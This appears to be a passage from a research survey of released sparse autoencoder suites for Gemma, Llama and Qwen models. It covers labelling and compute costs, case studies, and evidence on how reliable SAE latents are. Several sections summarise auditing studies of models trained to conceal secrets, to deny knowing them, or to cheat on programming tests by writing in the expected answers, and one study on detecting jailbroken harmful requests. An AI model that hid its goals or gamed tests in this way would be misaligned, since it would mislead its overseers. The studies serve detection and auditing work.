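| Detection test | 17,000 and 240 | $5,880 | $1,820 |
| Fuzzing test | 19,600 and 249 | $6,760 | $2,085 |

These estimates assume that the model answers directly, without writing out its reasoning first. That seems reasonable, since Paulo and colleagues found that asking Llama to reason step by step made labelling much slower without making the labels significantly better. OpenAI halves its prices for jobs that can wait, which would halve the last column.

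The price depends heavily on the model and the month. EleutherAI's shorter prompts would cost about $230 per million labels with GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous version. They would have cost over $1,000 before July 2026, when OpenAI cut that model's price by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

At GPT-6 Luna's prices, labelling all 16,000 latents in a narrow SAE costs about $3, and running both tests on them costs $64. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, labelling costs $26 and testing costs $510. Testing every label in the first Gemma Scope would cost almost as much as training the suite. But testing 500 labels to estimate their average quality costs about $2.

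A cheaper test uses a small model to measure how similar a label is to each passage. It cost $500 per million latents in 2024. However, its scores correlated with human ratings at just 0.32, against 0.69 for fuzzing, so it is best for filtering out very bad labels.

Spending more on labels doesn't solve the problem of latents that rarely fire. Paulo and colleagues collected passages from 10 million tokens of web text, split into pieces of 256 tokens. In the 131,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never fired on this text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% never fired. Anyone who labels a wide SAE using short passages may wrongly conclude that many latents are dead.

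Labels for some suites are free. The EleutherAI team and Neuronpedia released labels for the residual-stream SAEs of Gemma 2 9B at both main widths, for the model's narrower MLP SAEs, and for EleutherAI's own Llama 3.1 8B SAEs.

### Running a downloaded SAE

Using an SAE mainly requires enough GPU memory to hold it alongside the language model. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. DeepMind trained its SAEs at 32 bits, but Lieberum and colleagues found that switching both the SAE and the model to 16 bits made a negligible difference to delta loss at a given L0.

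Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, so it needs 5.2 GB of memory. An SAE with 16,000 latents adds only 0.15 GB, and the pair will run on many gaming PCs. Gemma 2 9B needs 18.5 GB, and an SAE with 131,000 latents adds 1.9 GB. They just fit on a 24 GB card, but a 48 GB card is more practical because processing text also takes memory. For example, storing the activations of all 131,000 latents for a 1,024-token passage takes half a gigabyte at 32 bits.

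| Model and SAEs | Memory for parameters | Suitable GPU | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one 16K SAE | 5.4 GB | 8 to 24 GB card | $0.17 (24 GB RTX 3090) |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16K SAEs at all 78 sites | 17 GB | 24 GB card | $0.17 (RTX 3090) |
| Gemma 2 9B, one 131K SAE | 20.4 GB | 48 GB card | $0.33 (RTX A6000) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131K SAEs on the residual stream at all 42 layers | 97 GB | Two 80 GB cards | $2.70 (two A100s) |
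| Gemma 3 27B, one 262K SAE | 60 GB | 80 GB card | $1.35 (A100) |

The A100 prices come from Mills. The other prices are the lowest that *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a price tracker, listed for those cards on 3 December 2026. Some of the cheapest listings are for other people's machines, which may be less reliable than a large provider's.

These are small sums for most research budgets. A hundred hours on the 48 GB card costs $33, and the whole 16K grid for Gemma 2 2B fits on a card that many people own. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than their speed suggests, because all of their parameters have to be loaded. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 61 GB without an SAE. Models with 70 billion parameters or more need several large cards.

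Disk space and download time can matter for work on many layers. One 131K SAE for Gemma 2 9B is about 3.8 GB at 32-bit precision. A set for all 126 sites is about 470 GB, which takes at least an hour to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

### What a download doesn't save

Because reconstruction quality varies with the type of text, users should repeat DeepMind's measurements on their own text. Measuring delta loss for Gemma 2 9B on about 2 million tokens, as many as Lieberum and colleagues used, takes about three minutes on an H100 and costs about 15 cents.

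Checking what individual latents represent is slower. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages, which would take about six hours at half a minute per passage. Rating every latent in a 16K SAE as thoroughly would take nearly 1,200 hours, so researchers have to choose which latents to check by hand. They also have to test the effect of steering with a latent separately, because a label based on where it fires may not describe that effect. One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the text it fired on had no simple pattern.

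A study also needs baselines, such as a linear probe for detection or a simple steering vector. Researchers have to collect and label the same number of examples for these whether they download an SAE or train their own. At $50 an hour, two weeks of a researcher's time costs $4,000, more than ten times the price of training a single wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

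## What have independent researchers done with the suites?

Researchers outside the large laboratories have used the suites to study how a model recognises names, to look for facts that someone had trained a model to hide, and to compare latents across every layer of several models. Much of this work relies on SAELens, a free Python library for loading and training SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a free website for browsing latents. Both come from Decode Research, a small, grant-funded group.

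### One study, step by step

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model keeps track of which names it recognises. This bears on why models hallucinate, because a model that doesn't recognise a name may either refuse to answer or make something up. They used Gemma Scope to study Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Javier Ferrando was at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Oscar Obeso was at ETH Zürich. They did the work through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, with some funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity.

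The team first sorted names into known and unknown. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as when a player was born. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team dropped the names in between. These labels are rough, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a city that wasn't in its training data.

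The next step is to load a model and an SAE, which now takes a few lines of code. The main example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* uses a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It is an easy mistake to load the language model with the default settings of TransformerLens, a related library, because these settings alter the activations and most SAEs are meant for the raw ones. A single command then turns the activations for a text into the strength of each latent on every token.

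Ferrando and colleagues then compared the latents on the two groups of names, looking only at the last token of each name. For every latent in every layer, they calculated:

s = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

A latent could score high by responding only to unfamiliar basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues scored the four types of name separately and ranked latents by their lowest score. In this invented example, they would choose latent B. The Qwen team later used the same kind of score to find latents for toxic text.

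| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The team also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2B model, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best latent for unknown names fired on three invented examples: a player called Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A separate latent fired on LeBron James and the real film and song titles. As a further check, the team tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and those for unknown names fired more often on these songs.

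### Reading a latent's examples

A latent chosen this way still needs checking on ordinary text, because it may respond to some other difference between the two groups of names. Neuronpedia has a page for each latent it covers, with an automatic label, the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and the output tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can also enter their own text to see where the latent fires, if the model is running on the site.

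Ferrando and colleagues also used these examples to study a second type of latent, one that differed between a chat model's correct and incorrect answers. It activated most strongly on news reports about a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a patient whose condition had not been disclosed. None of these passages came from the team's own questions, so they are good evidence that the latent is related to missing information. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it would rank a random answer from one group above a random answer from the other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

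Neuronpedia's examples come from a limited sample of text. The page for one Llama Scope latent, for instance, uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would have about three examples. The passages are also an eighth as long as the SAE's training texts, and Paulo and colleagues found that short passages make some latents look dead.

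Labels can be wrong even with plenty of examples, because some latents are better described by the token that comes next than by the one they fire on. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin (2025), describes a latent labelled "citation numbers" for which the next token was "8" in every example. A new labelling method that also used next tokens produced the label "say 8". Lin warns that this method may miss patterns across longer stretches of text.

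### Testing the latent

The examples show when a latent fires, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, a researcher can steer with the latent's direction d, or ablate it, which means setting its strength f to zero:

Steering: x_new = x + αd

Ablation: x_new = x − fd

By default, SAELens gives the model the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. Turning on the library's error term adds back what the SAE missed, as in Goodfire's steering method. One of the guide's examples, which uses another library, NNsight, omits the error term, so anyone who copies it will measure the combined effect of the ablation and the reconstruction error.

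Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the latent for unknown names made the model refuse almost every question. Turning up the latent for known names made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, an unknown name. Refusals fell sharply when they removed the direction of the latent for unknown names from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so the chat model seems to have reused directions that existed before Google trained it to refuse.

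They also found part of the mechanism. Some attention heads (separate units within an attention sublayer) normally copy facts from a name to the end of the question, and these heads attended less to unknown names. Turning up the latent for unknown names also reduced the heads' attention to famous names, which would leave the model with fewer facts to use in its answer.

### Comparing it with a baseline

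The added steering vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, so if the two were at right angles, the original activation would make up only a fifth of the resulting vector's squared length. A change that large might disrupt a model whatever its direction, so Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, which is the right baseline for steering.

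Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model from a different family, and again found the signal in the middle layers, which suggests that the finding isn't specific to Gemma. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.887 for a linear probe, the usual baseline for detection. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide (0.731 to 0.898 for the latent), so a real gap could easily go unnoticed.

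### What Neuronpedia hosts

Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small and included a game in which players wrote explanations for them. In March 2025, it covered 11 models and more than 60 million latents and other directions (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). The code has been public since then, so a group with its own SAEs can run a private copy. By October 2026, the site listed 40 models and held more than five terabytes of data.

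Gemma Scope 2 accounts for a large part of this. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues counted more than 64 million latents with pages across the ten Gemma 3 models, though some were still uploading (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026). Coverage of Qwen-Scope is much thinner. The suite has 544 SAEs, but in May 2026 Lin and Chanin announced pages for only one middle layer each of Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The pages they announced for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B show SAEs by an individual researcher, Adam Karvonen, instead of Alibaba's. Anyone who wants to use the other Qwen-Scope layers has to download them and label the latents.

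Neuronpedia also traces circuits. When a user enters a prompt, it takes a few seconds to draw an attribution graph of the latents that led to the next token. It first supported Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope transcoders, and added Gemma 3 in January 2026. In one outside project that Neuronpedia featured, Giuseppe Birardi automated the slow work of grouping a graph's latents into concepts. On prompts about US state capitals, latents in early layers worked across many prompts, while those in late layers mostly promoted one answer. The graphs had a replacement score of about 0.54, so a little over half of the influence on the output passed through latents and the rest through reconstruction error, which nobody can label.

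Live use is less consistently available for the largest models. In January 2026, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page let visitors browse latents but carried a notice that inference was not enabled. The site had announced in November 2025 that the same SAE accepted new prompts through its API, so either the notice was out of date or live use required writing some code. In the same announcement, the site introduced pages for the three Gemma 2 27B SAEs but listed no live functions for them. Researchers can also experiment on models too large for their own hardware through NDIF, a shared service described in *NNsight and NDIF* that runs their code on hosted models.

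Larger models have since become easier to host. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presented faster software that Neuronpedia now uses for models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the site's list of releases has no SAE for that model.

### Looking for secrets

In two studies, researchers used released SAEs to look for things that a model had learned to conceal. The researchers created the secrets themselves, so they could check whether an investigator had found the right answer.

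In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues at Warsaw University of Technology, the IDEAS Research Institute, Oxford and Anthropic trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never used the word itself. Another always answered as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man). A third followed instructions encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The researchers used Gemma Scope to examine the first two, which were versions of Gemma 2 9B, and Goodfire's SAE to examine the third, a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

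A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, with or without a list of active latents. To keep common latents from filling the list, the team ranked them by:

score = (average strength) × log(1 / share of tokens on which the latent fires)

With natural logarithms, a latent with an average strength of 10 that fires on a tenth of all tokens scores 23. One with half that strength that fires on a thousandth of tokens scores 34.5 and ranks higher.

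When the models answered ordinary questions, descriptions of the SAE latents improved the guesses in most settings. Descriptions taken from the original models barely helped, so the useful information came from the secret training. The SAEs were less effective than starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", which let the guesser succeed over 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instructions.

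The SAEs and other internal methods had looked much better in an earlier draft because the Gemma models had been trained almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left traces of it throughout their activations. The team fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations. Other studies that plant a behaviour with a small, narrow dataset could have the same problem. The group's first study of the secret-word game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had found both internal methods and ordinary prompting effective.

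*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of secrets. The work was only partly independent, because the researchers came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, MATS, the University of Freiburg and Anthropic. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

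With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best prompting tool raised the rate to 58%, but Goodfire's SAE gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The SAE did help with one model, which was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws, and its successes rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

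Some of the failures came from the agent. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE surfaced latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the latents heavily before the agent could use them. A better investigator might get more out of the same SAE. However, Goodfire trained it on the original Llama model, so it may have no latent for a behaviour that the altered models learned later.

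### Studies of every layer

A full suite helps most in studying how something changes from layer to layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) of Peking University studied every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They did most of the analysis without running the models on text. They multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. They counted a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were closely related, such as "cold", "freezing" and "ice", and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

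In the two Gemma models, about a quarter of latents passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma's use of one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict them, while Llama uses two. When they tested Llama's latents against the input matrix instead, many in the early layers passed. The percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the overall pattern changed little when they varied those thresholds.

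They then checked the results by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. The difference between Gemma and Llama is clearest in the earliest and latest layers, so an SAE for one middle layer could not have revealed it.

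*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 in a similar way, with an SAE at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, to examine whether automatic labels still hold when a text's language, script or wording changes. The study repeated its main analyses on Gemma 3 1B and 12B and on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. It used released SAEs to test the tools that people actually use.

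In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) of the Polytechnic University of Valencia tested whether DeepMind's SAEs still work after pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Removing 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights with a method called Wanda raised the FVU only from 0.267 to 0.283. They conclude that the SAEs remain usable up to 50% pruning, partly because the FVU for Gemma 3 1B was still just 0.024 at that level. But that model's perplexity, roughly the number of candidates for each next token, had risen from 64 to 34,020, so the SAE was reconstructing the activations of a model that could no longer predict text. The Gemma 2 result at 30% is more useful because perplexity rose only from 410 to 489.

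### Who could have trained their own?

The table gives the estimated cost of training similar SAEs once, at the previous section's prices. For the studies of every layer, the estimates are for residual-stream SAEs of each suite's narrower width, trained on 8 billion tokens. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), apparently by a single author, used one Gemma Scope 2 SAE to explore how Gemma 3 4B represents different kinds of statement.

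| Study | SAEs | Estimated computation |
|---|---|---|
| *Falsehood and Impossibility* | One layer of Gemma 3 4B | $8 for 500 million tokens |
| Cywiński and colleagues (Llama part); Sheshadri and colleagues | One layer of Llama 3.3 70B | $180 per billion tokens |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (27B part) | All 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B | $1,900 |
| Ferrando and colleagues; Liu and Deng | All layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | $2,000 |

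Researchers who studied a single layer could have trained their own SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of versions of a 70B model, so the cost of one SAE would hardly have mattered to them. The studies that the suites most likely made affordable are those that covered every layer. A well-funded laboratory could pay $2,000, but many students could not, and failed runs, tests of different sparsity levels and labelling would make the real cost several times higher. Training the SAEs would also have taken up much of a short research placement such as Ferrando and Obeso's.

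Some groups trained their own SAEs because no suite had what they needed. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used EleutherAI's library to train SAEs for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, sizes that Qwen-Scope still doesn't cover. It kept the default settings and an L0 of 192, nearly twice the usual limit for a sparse SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because Qwen-Scope has only the base versions. Its SAEs cover every layer and all three sites.

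Borobia and colleagues also trained 80 small SAEs of their own, but each saw just 1.5 million tokens of text, which made them less reliable. When they trained two on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the latents had a close match. Their main finding, that rare latents survive pruning better than common ones, comes from these SAEs. It needs a further check because the SAEs for the original and pruned models seem to have had the same random starting point. A latent that seldom fires changes little in training, so some rare latents may match only because neither copy changed much from that starting point.

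None of these studies shows what would have happened without the releases. The researchers might have trained smaller SAEs, used probes, or studied something else. AuditBench comes closest to a controlled comparison because it tested the same agent with and without the SAE, but this measures the value of the tool rather than the value of publishing it.

### How many people use the suites?

There is no good count of the suites' users. Downloads include repeat downloads by the same person or program, and citations include papers that mention a suite only as background. Neuronpedia's figures have similar problems. By June 2025 its users had made almost 5,000 attribution graphs, and its API had handled a record 100,000 calls in a day. But one script can make thousands of calls, and in May 2026 Lin and Chanin asked users to stop fetching latents one at a time and download the full files instead.

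Published papers at least show that people are still using the suites. By August 2026, the two studies above and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) had used Gemma Scope 2, which came out in December 2025. Some of this work has also earned academic recognition. *Do I Know This Entity?* was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference that gives oral slots to only a small share of papers.

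Judging by the author lists, many of the best-known users had help from the people who made the suites. The study of known and unknown names has four authors, two of whom, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on Gemma Scope. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* has seven authors, three of whom worked on Gemma Scope. These projects show what newcomers can do with a released suite and expert mentors. The studies from Valencia and Peking are better evidence that people can use a released suite without its makers' help, since none of their authors worked on Gemma Scope.

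### Do free suites narrow the field?

Training SAEs takes time and money, so researchers will tend to study the few models that have public ones. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, state that they built each of their secret-keeping models on a model that already had public SAEs. Of the 40 models that Neuronpedia listed in October 2026, 18 were versions of Gemma and 12 were versions of Qwen. Gaps within a suite also affect which models researchers use. Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so for part of their study Ferrando and colleagues used an older Gemma model for which someone else had trained an SAE.

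This can also keep researchers working on old models. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* still used Gemma 2 2B for its tests, though the model was more than two years old and far behind the best ones available. If newer models hallucinate or hide information in different ways, even a large body of research on Gemma 2 may be of little use for understanding them. Sheshadri and colleagues list their reliance on one base model as a limitation for the same reason.

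The counterargument is that a shared set of SAEs makes results comparable. The October paper proposes a new kind of SAE and uses Gemma 2 2B so that the new SAEs can be compared with Gemma Scope's on 113 classification tasks. It gives the exact file names, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Without a common reference, each group would compare its method with a baseline it had trained itself, perhaps without much care. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, since some of the paper's other SAEs were trained on 50 million tokens and Gemma Scope's were trained on at least 80 times as many.

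*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can perform alike on tests without having learned the same features, so separate SAEs can't replace a shared one, even if they are equally good. But studies that share an SAE also share its faults. If a Gemma Scope latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should, ten studies that use it will all miss those cases, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

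The suites probably do more good than harm, because most of the groups that use them could not have covered many models anyway. Still, the narrower range of models studied is a real drawback, and the easiest remedy is to repeat a finding on a second model family. Ferrando and colleagues did this and found that steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, where they had done most of their work.

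## How far can the released features be trusted?

Released features are more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for measuring it. A latent can point researchers to something unexpected in a model or dataset, but simpler methods have usually done better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who helped build Gemma Scope.

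### Known faults

A small reconstruction error can completely remove a concept from the reconstruction. In the first section's worked example, the SAE reconstructs the activation (−0.8, −1.9, 1.0) as (−1.2, −1.6, 1.0), an error of about 5%. Suppose the model represents some concept along the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). The concept's strength is 0.5 in the real activation (−0.64 + 1.14) but zero in the reconstruction (−0.96 + 0.96), so the active latents contain no trace of it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a milder case in Gemma 2 9B, where probes for harmful requests generally did slightly worse on SAE reconstructions than on raw activations (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*).

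Because of feature splitting, turning off one latent may leave much of a concept in place, as could happen with Llama Scope's cluster of latents for historical tragedies. Splitting also makes it harder to choose latents for steering. Experiments in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) showed that using only the latents with the highest statistical scores made steering weaker than it could have been. Latents whose directions were similar to that of a linear probe worked about as well as the top-scoring ones.

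Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, seems to depend on how sparse an SAE is. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up words that often occur together. At an L0 of 20, this raised the absorption score, where higher means less absorption, from 90.8 to 94.6. At L0 values of 80 and 160, the score was about 99 without masking, and masking lowered it slightly. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, with L0 targets of 10 and 100 at every layer, so 100 is probably the better choice for someone who needs a latent to fire in every relevant case. The evidence for this choice is thin, because the SAEs in the study had only 4,096 latents.

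A latent can miss cases that its label covers, even when the label fits every example a researcher looks at. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a Gemma Scope latent with a label about mentions of living rooms. It separated English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Other labels are wrong. A latent that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

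Average readability scores can also be misleading because they count every latent equally. Suppose 40 of an SAE's 16,000 latents are unreadable, and each fires on half of all tokens. They are only 0.25% of the dictionary, but at an L0 of 100 they make up a fifth of the latents active on a typical token. Smith and colleagues found that frequent latents were less readable in the SAEs they tested, so the latents that fire on a given sentence will tend to be harder to interpret than a random sample from the dictionary. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

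An SAE's dictionary also depends on its random starting point, as Borobia and colleagues found with their small SAEs. A result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) may help explain this. After 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its latents' directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If an SAE makes most of its progress by adjusting whatever directions it begins with, a different start will lead to a different dictionary. So if a released SAE has no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

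### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether Gemma Scope's latents make better classifiers than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the text and saved the layer 20 activation at the last token.

An SAE probe is a linear probe that uses latents instead of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues gave it the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual kind of linear probe) and a small neural network. They expected the SAE probe to do better when the training data were poor, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn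 coincidental patterns.

Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not improve the average with small or unbalanced training sets either.

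Validation data are unreliable when many labels are wrong or when the test text differs from the training text, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe did no better when labels were wrong, and it often did worse on eight tasks where the test text differed, for example by being in another language.

The SAE probes may have failed on unfamiliar text because they relied on irrelevant latents. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop they were trying to explain. A bigger problem seems to be that relevant latents, like the one for living rooms, don't generalize to new kinds of text.

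The latents were more useful for finding problems in the datasets. One fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that were labelled "grammatical" in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. In a sample of 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Another latent helped to separate AI-written from human text but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI text was more likely to end in a full stop.

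Ordinary probes could also uncover both problems. To find the punctuation clue, the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it responded most. The SAE's main advantage was convenience, since Neuronpedia already had example pages for its latents.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 60 tasks, and the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

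These results apply directly to released suites, because the team used Gemma Scope's SAEs and repeated the core tests on Llama Scope. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had worked on Gemma Scope, so they had no obvious reason to discredit it.

### Detecting harmful requests

In the DeepMind post, Smith and colleagues ran a test closer to a real safety use, checking whether Gemma Scope's latents could detect harmful requests that came with an unfamiliar jailbreak. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

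The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless by adding an instruction, such as one to count the words instead of carrying out the request. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions.

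A linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs' training text was part of the problem, because DeepMind had trained its first chat SAEs on ordinary documents in chat format. Training the SAEs further on Gemma's own responses improved the results, but not enough to match the linear probe.

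As in the MIT study, the latents helped to clean up the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes fired on question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from fixing a problem the SAE had exposed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the comparison against SAEs, though they think they could have found the problem in other ways.

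Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusions in an exchange copied into the post's comments. He argued that the experiment really tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, and that this hypothesis could be false even if an SAE separated a model's concepts perfectly. In his view, the result counted against interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

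A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Performing almost as well as the linear probe would have been good enough, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concept.

Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe learns the definition of harm in the labels, while an SAE may have learned the model's own, slightly different concept. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, which seems reasonable. The study of known and unknown names by Ferrando and colleagues, in which steering with latents changed how often Gemma refused, is closer to such a test.

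The two sides also disagreed about what SAEs are for. The DeepMind team thought they were most promising for discovery, where nobody knows beforehand what to look for. Marks estimated that discovery accounted for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He thought more of the value came from controlling behaviour that researchers can name but can't isolate with labelled data.

Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. Researchers can remove the latents for gender without collecting data on gender. However, Marks accepted that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which weakens the example. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

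### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers took 500 latents from each of four Gemma Scope SAEs and used the latents' Neuronpedia labels as the concepts to steer towards. They then steered the model with each latent while it answered ordinary instructions.

A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

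score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a response that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores zero.

The table shows averages over the four SAEs' layers. Difference in means is a steering vector calculated by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples.

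| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
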